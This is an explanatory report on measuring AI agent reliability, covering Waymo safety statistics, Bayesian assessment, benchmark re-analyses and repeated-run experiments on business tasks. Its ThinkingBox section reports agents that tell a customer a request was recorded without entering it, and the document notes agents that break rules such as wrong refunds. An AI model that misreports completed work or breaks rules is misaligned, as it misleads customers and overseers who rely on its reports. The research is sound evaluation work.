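The evidence that serious crashes fell is strong, although it rests on only three events. Even if that count was low by chance and the true average was nearly nine, the reduction would still be about 85%. Detecting a small improvement in a very rare outcome takes billions of miles, but detecting a large improvement in a less rare one takes far fewer.

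TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a lower crash rate for Waymo, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception, although Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.

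Waymo's cars haven't yet driven far enough to show whether they cause fewer deaths than human drivers. At the human rate in RAND's calculation, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, there would be about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. If the cars had no deaths over that distance, the upper limit on their death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, just above the human rate. A single death would raise it to 1.75. Waymo's headline category combines deaths with serious injuries. The national death rate also covers motorways and country roads, so it is only a rough standard for city taxis.

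Results for single cities can rest on just as little evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes after 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over that distance. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would have had none about 15% of the time. Waymo's record of zero in Los Angeles is convincing because human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes there.

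The record also doesn't cover conditions the cars haven't met. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts caution that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads, and Waymo notes that its current cities have no appreciable snowfall. The cars were already carrying passengers when they built this record, so it doesn't contradict Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that test-driving can't prove a car is safe before release.

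### Starting from weak beliefs

An assessor usually knows something before testing starts, such as how earlier versions performed. Bayesian statistics can combine that knowledge with test results. But the assessor must first supply a prior, which is an estimate of how likely each possible failure rate is, and few people can defend one in detail.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. It then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the lowest confidence after testing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails on no more than one demand in 1,000. The assessor believes this partly because the system's developers had to follow a strict industrial standard.

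Suppose the airline wants to claim that its agent fails on at most 1% of refunds, and the assessor will say only that there is a probability θ (theta) that the rate is 0.1% or lower. The least favourable prior puts all of θ at exactly 0.1% and everything else just above 1%, where a bad agent has the best chance of passing. After n refunds without a failure, the lowest possible confidence in the claim is

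θ × 0.999^n / (θ × 0.999^n + (1 − θ) × 0.99^n).

Reaching 95% confidence takes 83 clean refunds if θ is 90%, 326 if it is 50%, and 569 if it is 10%, so a sceptic needs about seven times as much testing as an optimist. The method can also show that a belief is too vague to be useful. If the assessor says only that the agent has a 70% chance of meeting the 1% limit, the least favourable prior puts good agents just within the limit and bad agents just outside it. Confidence then stays at 70% however many clean tests are run, because the results can't be used to distinguish the two.

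### When clean results lower confidence

These calculations assume that the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao examined what happens when an assessor slightly doubts this. Their model uses the overall probability of failure and the probability that a failure follows a failure. When the second is at its maximum, the system either passes every test or fails every test. A system that falls short of a standard of one failure in 10,000 tests could then have up to a 99.99% chance of a perfect record, however long the test.

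They considered three assessors who began 60%, 63% and 83% confident that a nuclear protection system met that standard. Each allowed a 5% chance that successes and failures came in clusters and a 5% chance that they tended to alternate. If the assessors had ignored these doubts, their confidence would have risen towards certainty as the system passed more tests without failing. With the doubts included, the lowest confidence consistent with their beliefs rose at first and then fell towards zero. The possibility of clustering caused the fall, while the possibility of alternation made no visible difference.

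A simplified example with invented numbers shows why. Before testing, the airline thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent fails on 0.1% of refunds, a 5% chance that it fails on just over 1%, and a 5% chance that the agent is bad and the program that checks the results can't detect its mistakes. After 200 refunds with no reported failures, the airline can be about 93% confident that the agent fails on only 0.1%. After 3,000, its confidence drops to 47%, because even an agent that good would probably have failed at least once by then, while a program that can't detect mistakes would report success every time.

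This fall in confidence depends on assuming that even a good agent fails occasionally. If we believe there is a real chance that the agent never fails on this work, a long clean record still counts in its favor. Salako and Zhao report that, in preliminary results, this belief removed much of the disagreement. Their warning still fits agent benchmarks well, since some airline tests would pass an agent that paid with the wrong credit card. Planted errors can test a checking program just as they can test human reviewers.

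### Carrying the methods to language models

Zhao later worked with Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on HIP-LLM, which applies related ideas to language models. It replaces the single prior with a range of priors, which gives a range of conclusions. An assessor might say that a model's success rate is probably between 80% and 90%, and that this opinion deserves as much weight as 30 to 100 test results. In a simplified version with one type of work, 300 successes in a row would then give an expected success rate of between 95% and 99.1%, depending on which end of each range is right. The wider that final range is, the more the airline's conclusion still depends on opinion.

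HIP-LLM also uses results from one type of work to estimate reliability on related types. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues tested four models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two sets of coding problems and two of reading questions. Results on one coding set influence the estimate for the other, but not the estimates for reading. If an airline could justify treating refunds and cancellations as related in this way, it would need fewer tests of each. But this depends on a judgement about which skills go together, and if that judgement is wrong, success on easy work could hide failure on hard work.

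The method then predicts how long a run of successes to expect. The four models had an 80–87% chance of answering the next question correctly. This calculation weighted the sets by size rather than by a real operational profile. At 87%, a model would answer ten questions in a row correctly only about a quarter of the time. Neither this prediction nor the definition of reliability behind it covers agents that carry memory from one task to the next.

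### How far the comparison holds

Agents are much easier to test than aircraft software. A flight-control program handles about ten inputs a second, so the one-in-a-billion standard for a ten-hour flight allows fewer than three failures per quadrillion inputs. Even a strict airline would perhaps require no more than one failure in 100,000 refunds. Butler and Finelli noted that testing could establish extreme reliability for a system that receives inputs rarely and can be tested quickly. If each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that a system with one input a month met the aircraft standard. Many copies of an agent can also be tested at the same time. At five minutes per conversation, 3,000 refunds would take one copy more than ten days, but a hundred copies would finish in two and a half hours.

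Butler and Finelli also pointed out that deciding whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. For agents, someone must also write each task. Both are harder when the work is varied. Waymo's cars do one job and meet new situations by driving, and police records show how often human drivers crash in the same places. An airline's customers can ask an agent for anything from a refund to help with a dead relative's ticket, and the airline may have no record of how often its own staff get such requests wrong.

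Agents also change faster than a long record can accumulate. Littlewood recommends treating a program as new after every repair, because one bad repair can do unlimited damage. By that rule, each release of Waymo's driving software would restart the count, and the record over 271.3 million miles is an average of all the versions that drove them. An airline that replaces its agent's model every few months would have to start again each time. It could rerun the same 3,000 refunds on the new model in an afternoon, provided nobody had used them to train or repair it. The old model's record could also justify a higher θ for the new one, but only if the airline has good reason to think the new one is no worse at refunds. Raising θ from 50% to 90% would cut the number of clean refunds needed from 326 to 83.

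## What re-analysis of benchmark records shows

Finding out which of two agents is better usually takes far fewer tasks than showing that either one is reliable. Suppose one agent handles 95% of an airline's refunds correctly and another handles 80%, and the weaker agent never succeeds where the stronger one fails. Their results will differ on 15% of refunds, so a test of 40 will produce about six differences, all favouring the stronger agent. If the two were equally good, one agent would do better on all six only about 3% of the time, so the airline can be fairly sure which to prefer. But neither agent meets the 99% standard, and showing that a third agent did would take 299 refunds without a failure.

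In 2026 several researchers re-analyzed published benchmark records, which list each agent's result on each task, to find out how many of the tasks were needed. Most of these analyses concern rankings, though some bear on whether success at one type of task predicts success at another.

### Replaying finished benchmarks

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, took finished benchmarks, hid the results, and revealed them gradually to see how soon the final verdict on each pair of agents became clear. At each stage, a program resamples the revealed tasks at least 200 times. It concludes that agent A is better than agent B if A leads in at least 95% of the resamples, and that A is not better if A leads in at most 5%. Otherwise it leaves the comparison unresolved. Huang replayed each comparison with at least 500 different task orders and counted a share of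 the benchmark as sufficient only if it met three targets:

- **Decision error:** the program contradicts the full benchmark in no more than 5% of replays. This applies separately to comparisons that A wins and comparisons that it doesn't.
- **Coverage:** in no more than 5% of replays does the program reach a conclusion before it has seen every group of tasks, roughly in proportion to the group's size. The groups are software projects in SWE-bench and industries in τ-bench.
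- **Unresolved comparisons:** no more than 25% of comparisons end without a conclusion. Without this limit, a program could avoid mistakes by deciding only the easy cases.

The table shows the smallest share sufficient to tell whether A leads at all, whether it leads by more than 5 percentage points, and whether it leads by more than 10. AppWorld tests agents that operate everyday apps by writing code, and SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 software repair tasks.

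| Benchmark | Tasks | Pairs of agents | Any lead | Over 5 points | Over 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 585 | 153 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| τ-bench (three industries) | 278 | 6 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 496 | 78 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | about 300 | 276 | none up to 95% | 55% | 35% |

About 88 tasks were therefore enough on AppWorld and 70 on τ-bench, although the τ-bench figure is based on only four agents. Both figures also depend on how cautious the program is. When Huang changed the 5% cutoff, the AppWorld result varied between 10% and 25%.

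SWE-bench Lite fails because too many of its agents have similar scores. On the full benchmark, 28% of the pairs finish within five points of each other, and even 285 tasks are usually too few to settle a gap that small. With 95% of the tasks revealed, 27% of comparisons were still unresolved, just over the limit. If the question is instead whether one agent leads by more than five points, most of these close pairs are easy to resolve because the answer is clearly no.

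With a quarter of the tasks revealed, 94% of comparisons on SWE-bench Verified were unresolved. Close contests can't be the whole explanation, because 54 of the 78 pairs finish more than ten points apart. The coverage rule is partly responsible, since the program must wait until every software project is properly represented. Huang found that coverage improved between 75% and 90% of the tasks, the same range in which the unresolved share fell below the limit. On SWE-bench Lite, lowering each project's quota by one task made 75% of the benchmark sufficient.

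Running the cheapest tasks first saved money but worked badly. Huang sorted the τ-bench tasks by cost and forced a conclusion after the cheapest quarter, which used only 11.5% of the full cost. The selected tasks missed the required mix of industries in every replay. The method got four of the five comparisons with a gap of more than five points wrong, and it got both of the ten-point cases wrong. An airline that tested agents only on its quickest requests could make the same mistake, because the best agent for those may not be the best for complicated refunds.

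### When the leading agents are nearly equal

Huang treats the full benchmark's result as correct, but when two agents are close, that result is partly luck. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 254 sets of results submitted to SWE-bench. The top two agents on SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved 378 tasks and both failed 86, so only the other 36 distinguish them, and each agent solved 18 of those. The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, so only the other 164 provide information about their order.

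Liu and colleagues then compared each pair of neighbours among the top thirty agents. None of the 29 gaps was larger than chance could explain. On the original SWE-bench test set, which has 2,294 tasks, the same test found larger gaps than chance could explain in 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. But scores there ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so both the wide gaps and the larger number of tasks helped to distinguish the agents.

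A tester would need about 734,000 tasks per agent to detect a gap of one task in 500 between two agents that solve about 75%, if each agent gets its own tasks. Giving both agents the same tasks would reduce that to roughly 240,000, based on how often neighbouring agents disagree. Ranking two agents therefore takes fewer tasks than certifying one only when the gap between them is reasonably large. An airline has little reason to measure so small a gap and could treat the agents as tied and choose the cheaper one. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026), also by Huang, reports that close differences in rank are often unresolved outside coding too, on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench.

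The scaffold can matter more than any of these gaps. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved between 168 and 317 tasks on SWE-bench Verified, depending on which of nine scaffolds it used. That range of 29.8 points is more than three times the spread of the top thirty. The submissions weren't a controlled experiment, so some of the range may reflect differences in how much work each team did.

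### Why more tasks stop helping

If switching scaffolds can change how models rank, testing each model in the same scaffold on more tasks won't show which model is better in general. To measure how much this matters, Hardy and colleagues analysed about 30,000 runs from the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds, and checked their findings on 13 benchmarks from another collection.

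Their method divides the variation in results into parts. Some models are better across the board, some do unusually well on particular tasks, and some do unusually well in particular scaffolds. For n tasks and a scaffolds, the ranking reliability of a benchmark is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × scaffold)/a + V(chance)/(n × a)].

Each V is a variance. V(model) measures lasting differences between models, which the ranking is meant to capture, and the other terms are noise. The result is near 0 if the ranking is mostly noise and near 1 if it would hold up under new conditions. Adding tasks shrinks the two terms that contain n but not the scaffold term. Most of these benchmarks used only two scaffolds, and none used more than three, so that term stays large.

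| Benchmark | Ranking models, current tasks | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking complete agents, current tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.148 | 0.153 | 0.974 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.572 | 0.669 | 0.944 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.841 | 0.892 | 0.972 |

The gain of about 0.10 on τ-bench Airline is the largest on any of the nine benchmarks. The estimates are imprecise because so few scaffolds were tested, but the ceiling follows from the formula.

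An airline that buys a finished agent can largely ignore this ceiling, because existing benchmarks rank complete agents, each with a fixed model and scaffold, consistently. The ceiling matters if the airline picks the top model from a leaderboard and builds its own scaffold around it.

Testing models on more types of work makes a general ranking more reliable in cases where adding tasks of the same type doesn't. A model may be unusually good at one benchmark, which distorts the ranking however many tasks that benchmark contains. Such advantages tend to average out across nine benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading a fixed number of tasks over all nine raises reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. When they drew random subsets of 15 real tasks from each benchmark, 135 in total, the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from all 1,117 tasks, and the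 same model came first 83% of the time.

The choice of benchmarks also matters. The estimated reliability fell most when Hardy and colleagues removed CORE-Bench Hard, which separates models especially well. Adding different kinds of tasks helps only if the question is about an agent's general ability. An airline that wants the best agent for handling refunds would learn little by adding competitive programming to its test.

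### Whether success carries over to other work

An airline with 100 types of work would need far fewer than 29,900 tasks if success on some types were strong evidence about the others. Hardy and colleagues' analysis gives a rough measure of how strong that evidence is, because it separates the ability a model shows across all benchmarks from the ability specific to one.

Ability is measured in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of success. Across models, the standard deviation is 0.78 for the general part of ability and 0.52 for the benchmark-specific part. The corresponding variances, 0.61 and 0.27, imply a correlation of about 0.69 between a model's underlying ability on one benchmark and on another. Knowing ability on one benchmark exactly would therefore account for about half of the variation in ability on another. The true correlation could be much higher or lower,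 since the plausible range for the benchmark-specific part runs from 0.12 to 0.80.

The published rankings agree much less than this. On average, any two of the nine benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. ScienceAgentBench and τ-bench Airline agree on about 79% of pairs, but SWE-bench Verified Mini and τ-bench Airline agree on only 51%, so a model's rank in software repair was almost useless for predicting its rank in airline service. Some of this disagreement is noise from short benchmarks and different scaffolds, which the estimate of 0.69 is meant to remove.

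An airline could not work out an agent's failure rate on a new type of work from its rank, even if rankings agreed perfectly. The average difficulty of a benchmark has a standard deviation of 2.45 on the same scale, about three times the general differences between models. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks of one type would succeed on only about 44% of tasks of a type one standard deviation harder. It could be the best agent available for both refunds and missed connections and still fail on most missed connections.

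Carry-over may also work better in one direction than the other. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did, can be used to predict its capability in other fields. Transcripts from coding and cybersecurity, where models work as agents, predicted capability in mathematics and science about as well as transcripts from those fields did. Predictions in the opposite direction were poor. For coding capability, the squared error was 18 times as large with mathematics transcripts, and 11 times as large with science transcripts, as with coding transcripts. A high mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that a model will be a good booking agent.

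The fields in these studies differ from each other much more than refunds and cancellations do, so carry-over within one airline's work may be stronger, but none of these records measures it.

### Shorter benchmarks

A developer who tests agents repeatedly can use past results to decide which tasks to keep. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved. A task that every agent solves, or that none does, can't help rank them. In a standard statistical model of test questions, the information a task provides about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the task, and is greatest when p is 50%.

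Ndzomga tried the rule on seven benchmarks, choosing the tasks without looking at the results of the agent under test. The rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks on each benchmark and reduced the total from 1,006 to 373. On the six benchmarks with cost records, the typical bill for testing one agent would fall from about $720 to about $280 if costs fall in proportion to the number of tasks.

The shortened benchmarks preserved rankings well. On τ-bench Airline, which shrank from 50 tasks to 28, the average rank correlation with the full benchmark was 0.94. Some of that agreement is automatic, because the 28 tasks make up more than half of the full score. Random selections of about the same size averaged 0.86, and the lowest was 0.71.

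Scores were less stable than rankings when the scaffold changed. Ndzomga selected tasks using agents built on some scaffolds, then tested agents built on another. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the selected tasks ranked 90% of agent pairs correctly, compared with 92.5% when the agents used for selection could include ones with the same scaffold. But the share of variation in full scores that the selected tasks could predict fell from 90% to 65%. A new scaffold can make the selected tasks easier or harder relative to the rest, which distorts every agent's predicted score without changing the order much.

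On SciCode, only four of 65 tasks fell within the 30–70% range, and the rankings based on them were poor. The method also requires running at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark first, and a large jump in capability can make the selected tasks too easy. Ndzomga advises against using the method for claims about absolute capability.

The rule would be especially unsuitable for certifying a reliable agent, because it discards the tasks that agents nearly always complete. These routine tasks may make up most of an airline's work, and an agent trusted to act alone must almost never fail on them. The rule also leaves fewer tasks to test on as agents improve. If earlier agents failed on 1% of attempts overall, no more than about 3% of tasks could have a success rate of 70% or lower.

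Predicting scores is easier when the new agent is a modified version of the old one. She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, studied 574 test runs of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. A full run has 519 questions and takes about three hours. They used the first half of the runs to choose questions and the second half to check the results. A fixed set of 100 questions, spread evenly from easy to hard, estimated the full score with an average error of 2.65 points. Random questions were only slightly worse, at 2.94 points. With 200 questions, a method that picks each question based on the previous answers reduced the error to 1.03 points. She and Lin still deployed the fixed sets because they were simpler to run.

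An average error of one percentage point is small for a developer checking whether last night's change helped, but for an airline that applies the 99% standard, it equals the entire allowed failure rate.

### When pass/fail scoring stops separating agents

*Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) argues that when leading agents tie, the scoring is often to blame, although the usual response is to write harder tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the top ten agents are within 3.6 points of each other and are statistically tied. Yet even together they solve only 91% of the tasks, so the benchmark still contains problems that none of them can solve.

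Errors in the tests are one reason the ranking is unclear. When researchers applied stricter tests, 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions failed, which would lower a score of 78% to about 64%. The rejection rate also varies between agents by about two points, while neighbouring agents are typically only 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Correcting the results reversed the order of eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that had not been tied. Removing the same share of successes at random reversed about as many pairs, which suggests that the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

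These errors are an even bigger problem for certification. If a checking program accepts that much faulty work, it cannot be used to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, no matter how many tasks the agent is tested on.

A pass/fail score also doesn't measure how far an agent exceeds the pass mark. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which entrants compete for the highest score. Dong and colleagues rescored its results as pass/fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten became indistinguishable, though the original scores divide them into three groups. Raising the pass mark to the winning human's score separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the older models then failed every contest. A graded score can distinguish agents over a wider range of ability than a single pass mark, which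 can only distinguish agents whose ability is near it.

They also reran 13 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done by typing commands, and recorded the quantity each test measures before it gives a pass or fail. Three models tied on passes. On one task that asks for faster code, all three passed every time, but Claude Opus 5's typical solution ran 10.9 times as fast as the starting program, compared with 1.3 times for the other two.

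Graded scoring works only for tasks with a natural scale, such as speed or cost. About 20% of Terminal-Bench tasks have one. Dong and colleagues found none in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. A refund is either correct or wrong, so an airline testing a refund agent can't use graded scoring to get more information from each task. It could score how long the conversation took, but that wouldn't measure how often the agent pays out the wrong amount.

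### From rankings to failure rates

None of these studies estimates how often an agent would fail on future work. Huang reveals a fixed set of tasks in different orders, and warns that the results don't extend to new tasks without further assumptions. Ndzomga's study and She and Lin's both predict the score on a full benchmark, whose tasks may not resemble the requests an airline receives or come in the same proportions.

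The formula for ranking reliability leaves out variation in task difficulty, which matters a great deal for a failure rate. If a tester happens to choose difficult tasks, every agent's score falls but the order stays the same, so the choice of tasks doesn't add noise to the ranking, though it does add noise to a test of whether one agent succeeds 99% of the time. Hardy and colleagues calculated a separate reliability for the scores themselves, which includes this variation. It was lower than the ranking reliability on all nine benchmarks, and on several it stayed near zero even as more tasks made the rankings more reliable.

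Rankings can still reduce the work of certification by showing which agent is worth certifying. If an airline is considering five agents, putting them all through the 299-refund test would take 1,495 runs. If all five fell just short of the 99% standard and their failures were unrelated, there would be a 23% chance that at least one passed. The airline could instead compare the five on 60 refunds each and put only the winner through the full test, which would take 599 runs in total. If the winner fell short of the standard, it would have at most a 5% chance of passing. The 299 refunds must be new ones, because the winner's lead on the first 60 was probably partly luck.

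## What repeated-run experiments show

A ranking based on one run per task can't show whether an agent that handled a refund correctly today would do so again tomorrow. To measure this, τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k runs of a task. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) cites its finding that GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% on retail customer-service tasks but a pass^8 of only 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if the model had a 61% chance of success on every task, so GPT-4o must have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others.

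### Twenty runs of 507 business tasks

Microsoft researchers ran a much larger experiment with ThinkingBox, a system for testing agents on office work. Its 507 tasks come from five invented organisations: an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. An agent may find the reservation and tell the guest it has added the request, but never enter it in the booking record. The test therefore compares the final records with the correct ones, and any wrong, missing or extra change counts as a failure. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the records.

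In the first results, which covered 12 models, GPT-5.4 had the highest pass@1, at 65%. It passed 91% of the tasks at least once in twenty runs, but only 25% of them in all twenty. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 18 models, five of which appear below.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks never passed | Passed 1–19 times | Passed all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
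| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

The counts are safer to compare than the paper's pass^20 percentages, which seem to mix two formulas. The 47.5% for Claude Opus 5 is the share of tasks it passed every time, while the 30.6% for GPT-5.4 includes partial credit for tasks it failed once or twice.

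Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have almost the same pass@1, but about 62% of Claude Opus 5's failed runs were on tasks it never passed, compared with 26% for GPT-5.4. An airline could have staff handle many of the requests that Claude Opus 5 fails, but with GPT-5.4 they would have to check nearly everything.

Retries would not help the less consistent agent unless someone could tell which attempt had worked. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs and found that 85% ended with a finished reply that contained no question. In 67%, the agent had also changed some records and received no error from the last tool it used. Most of these failures would look like successes to a customer. A real second attempt would also start from records the first had altered, whereas each run in the experiment started from the original records.

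If an agent passes all twenty runs of a task, the zero-failure formula shows only that its failure rate on that task is below 14%. An agent with a 97% chance of success on a task would pass all twenty runs 54% of the time, so Claude Opus 5 may still fall short of a 99% standard on some of the 241 tasks it always passed.

Repeating tasks also adds little information about how a model would perform on new ones. Each model made 10,140 runs, but the standard error of Claude Opus 5's score is 1.9 percentage points, about what 610 different tasks run once each would give. Results also varied between settings. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 81% of runs at the online shop and 50% at the hotel chain, where GPT-5.4 succeeded in 68%.

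A language model plays the customer, and it sometimes invents details. Two other models reviewed 19,390 of its follow-up messages and flagged 6.3% as containing unsupported or contradictory information, though human reviewers agreed with only about half of the flags they checked. The reviewing models flagged messages more often in conversations with GPT-5.4 than in those with Claude Opus 5. But they flagged only about 53 messages in 1,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, too few to explain most of GPT-5.4's failures.

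Real customers might cause more trouble than the simulated ones, who stay cooperative, never change their minds and never misremember a date. Li and colleagues also left out tasks with more than one defensible outcome, and they don't claim that the remaining tasks are a representative sample of office work.

### Why identical runs differ

The coding experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues helps explain why an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail at it in another. A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, each based on all the text before it. Across 60,000 runs, two attempts at a task usually diverged within the first 1% of the text.

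One task was to add a feature to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. In one run, the model then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more carefully and succeeded.

Developers can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than the most likely one. Even at a temperature of zero, which should make a model give the same answer every time, rounding errors and the way servers group requests cause differences. Bjarnason and colleagues found that a temperature of zero made runs diverge later but did not make scores steadier. It also lowered one agent's score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

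The stronger coding agent was also more consistent. The agent using Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, about three-quarters of its pass@1. The agent using DeepSWE-preview had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, less than half of its pass@1.

Because scores vary from run to run, a developer needs several runs to tell whether a change has improved an agent. The table shows how many full runs of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks each version of the agent needs for an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. It assumes a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs, the median in the experiment, and the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

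| Real gain | Runs of the benchmark per version | Total attempts for two versions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 2 | 2,000 |
| 2 points | 9 | 9,000 |
| 1 point | 36 | 36,000 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes roughly four times as many runs. Scores also vary more on a smaller benchmark. An airline with only 50 tasks, and results as variable as these, would need nearly 90 runs of each version to detect a two-point gain.

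### Longer tasks

An agent has more chances to go wrong on a long task than on a short one. Khanal and colleagues measured this effect on 396 tasks in three fields, sorted by how long they would take a person. Ten models with downloadable weights attempted each task three times. The last three columns show partial credit, the average share of each task that the agents completed.

| Time a person would need | Average pass@1 | Editing code | Web research | Processing documents |
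|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 50.5% | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Over 2 hours | 52.1% | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The headline result, a fall from 76.3% to 52.1%, measures average success rather than consistency. An agent that succeeds less often will usually have a lower pass^3, but it may still be consistent, failing the same long tasks every time. Khanal and colleagues also report that results varied more on long tasks for the strongest models and less for the weakest. Most of that pattern follows from the success rates. Pass/fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50%, and on long tasks the strongest models moved towards 50% while the weakest moved towards zero.

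The time a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how hard it is for an agent. Document work that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may require only four to eight actions from an agent, while code editing that takes a person as long requires 15 to 25. Agents did almost as well on the longest document tasks as on the shortest. A slow job for an airline's staff, such as comparing two long fare tables, is therefore not necessarily hard for an agent.

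Eight of the ten models that Khanal and colleagues tested did better on long tasks than they would if a long task were equivalent to four short ones, each with an independent chance of failure. Khanal and colleagues argue the opposite, that success falls faster than this calculation predicts. One of their examples is Qwen3 30B, which passed 75.8% of short tasks. It would be expected to pass 0.758^4, or 33%, of long tasks, but it passed 22.2%.

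They also suggest splitting long tasks into short ones, and estimate that this could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate on the longest tasks from 79.8% to 92.9%, its rate on short tasks. But if a task is split into four parts and all must succeed, the chance of success is 0.929^4, or about 74%, which is lower than the original 79.8%. Splitting helps only if someone can check each part and repair it before the agent continues.

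### Rewording requests and breaking tools

Most of these experiments repeat the same task in every run, but real customers phrase the same request in different ways, and booking systems sometimes go down. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents under such changes. The latest version of their study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted 165 general-assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks that earlier checks had found sound.

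| Property | What the testers did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | Whether the result, the types of action, their order and the cost stayed the same |
| Robustness | Reworded each request in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and renamed or reformatted data | Accuracy under each change, as a share of normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Asked the agent how confident it was after each task | Whether confidence matched the success rate, whether it was higher for successes than for failures, and a combined score |
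| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules in the records of each run | How often the agent broke a rule, and how serious the worst breach was |

These twelve measures are meant to separate reliability from accuracy. For example, if an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency is (2p − 1)². This equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two imaginary agents with 90% scores, Agent A, which has a 90% chance on every task, would score 0.64, and Agent B, which always fails the same five tasks, would score 1. (With only five runs per task, chance pushes the measured value up a little. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.2.)

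The separation lets a developer see whether a new model has become steadier or only more accurate. It also means that a poor agent can score well on consistency. *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of the Princeton dashboard that covers all 50 airline tasks, lists one agent with 21.3% accuracy and an outcome consistency of 0.72, and another with 58.4% accuracy and a consistency of 0.68. Failing more predictably would not make the first agent a better choice for an airline, so the airline has to consider accuracy alongside these measures.

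Reliability in this broad sense improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task. The formula may also contribute, because it counts a weak model that fails every time as consistent.

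On the 50 airline tasks, agents coped better with random tool failures than with reworded requests, keeping 86–100% of their accuracy in the first case and 77–100% in the second. The ThinkingBox results seem to conflict with this, because errors or unsuccessful searches that the agent didn't recover from accounted for about 80% of failures. But many of those errors were refusals, such as a system rejecting a change because a condition hasn't been met. An agent can often get past a temporary fault by trying again, but after a refusal it has to work out what to do differently. Li and colleagues also counted a failed run toward the 80% even if it had other faults, which raises the share.

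Agents became better at estimating their overall chance of success, but not consistently better at telling which answers were wrong. On GAIA, some of the newest models were worse at this than older ones. If an airline's agent reports 90% confidence on every refund and gets 90% of them right, its confidence is accurate on average but doesn't help the airline decide which refunds to pass to staff.

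Newer models also broke fewer rules. The most common violation in the airline tests was still a wrong charge or refund. On the full set of 50 tasks, even the most compliant agent broke a rule in about 5% of cases, based on a model's review of the records.

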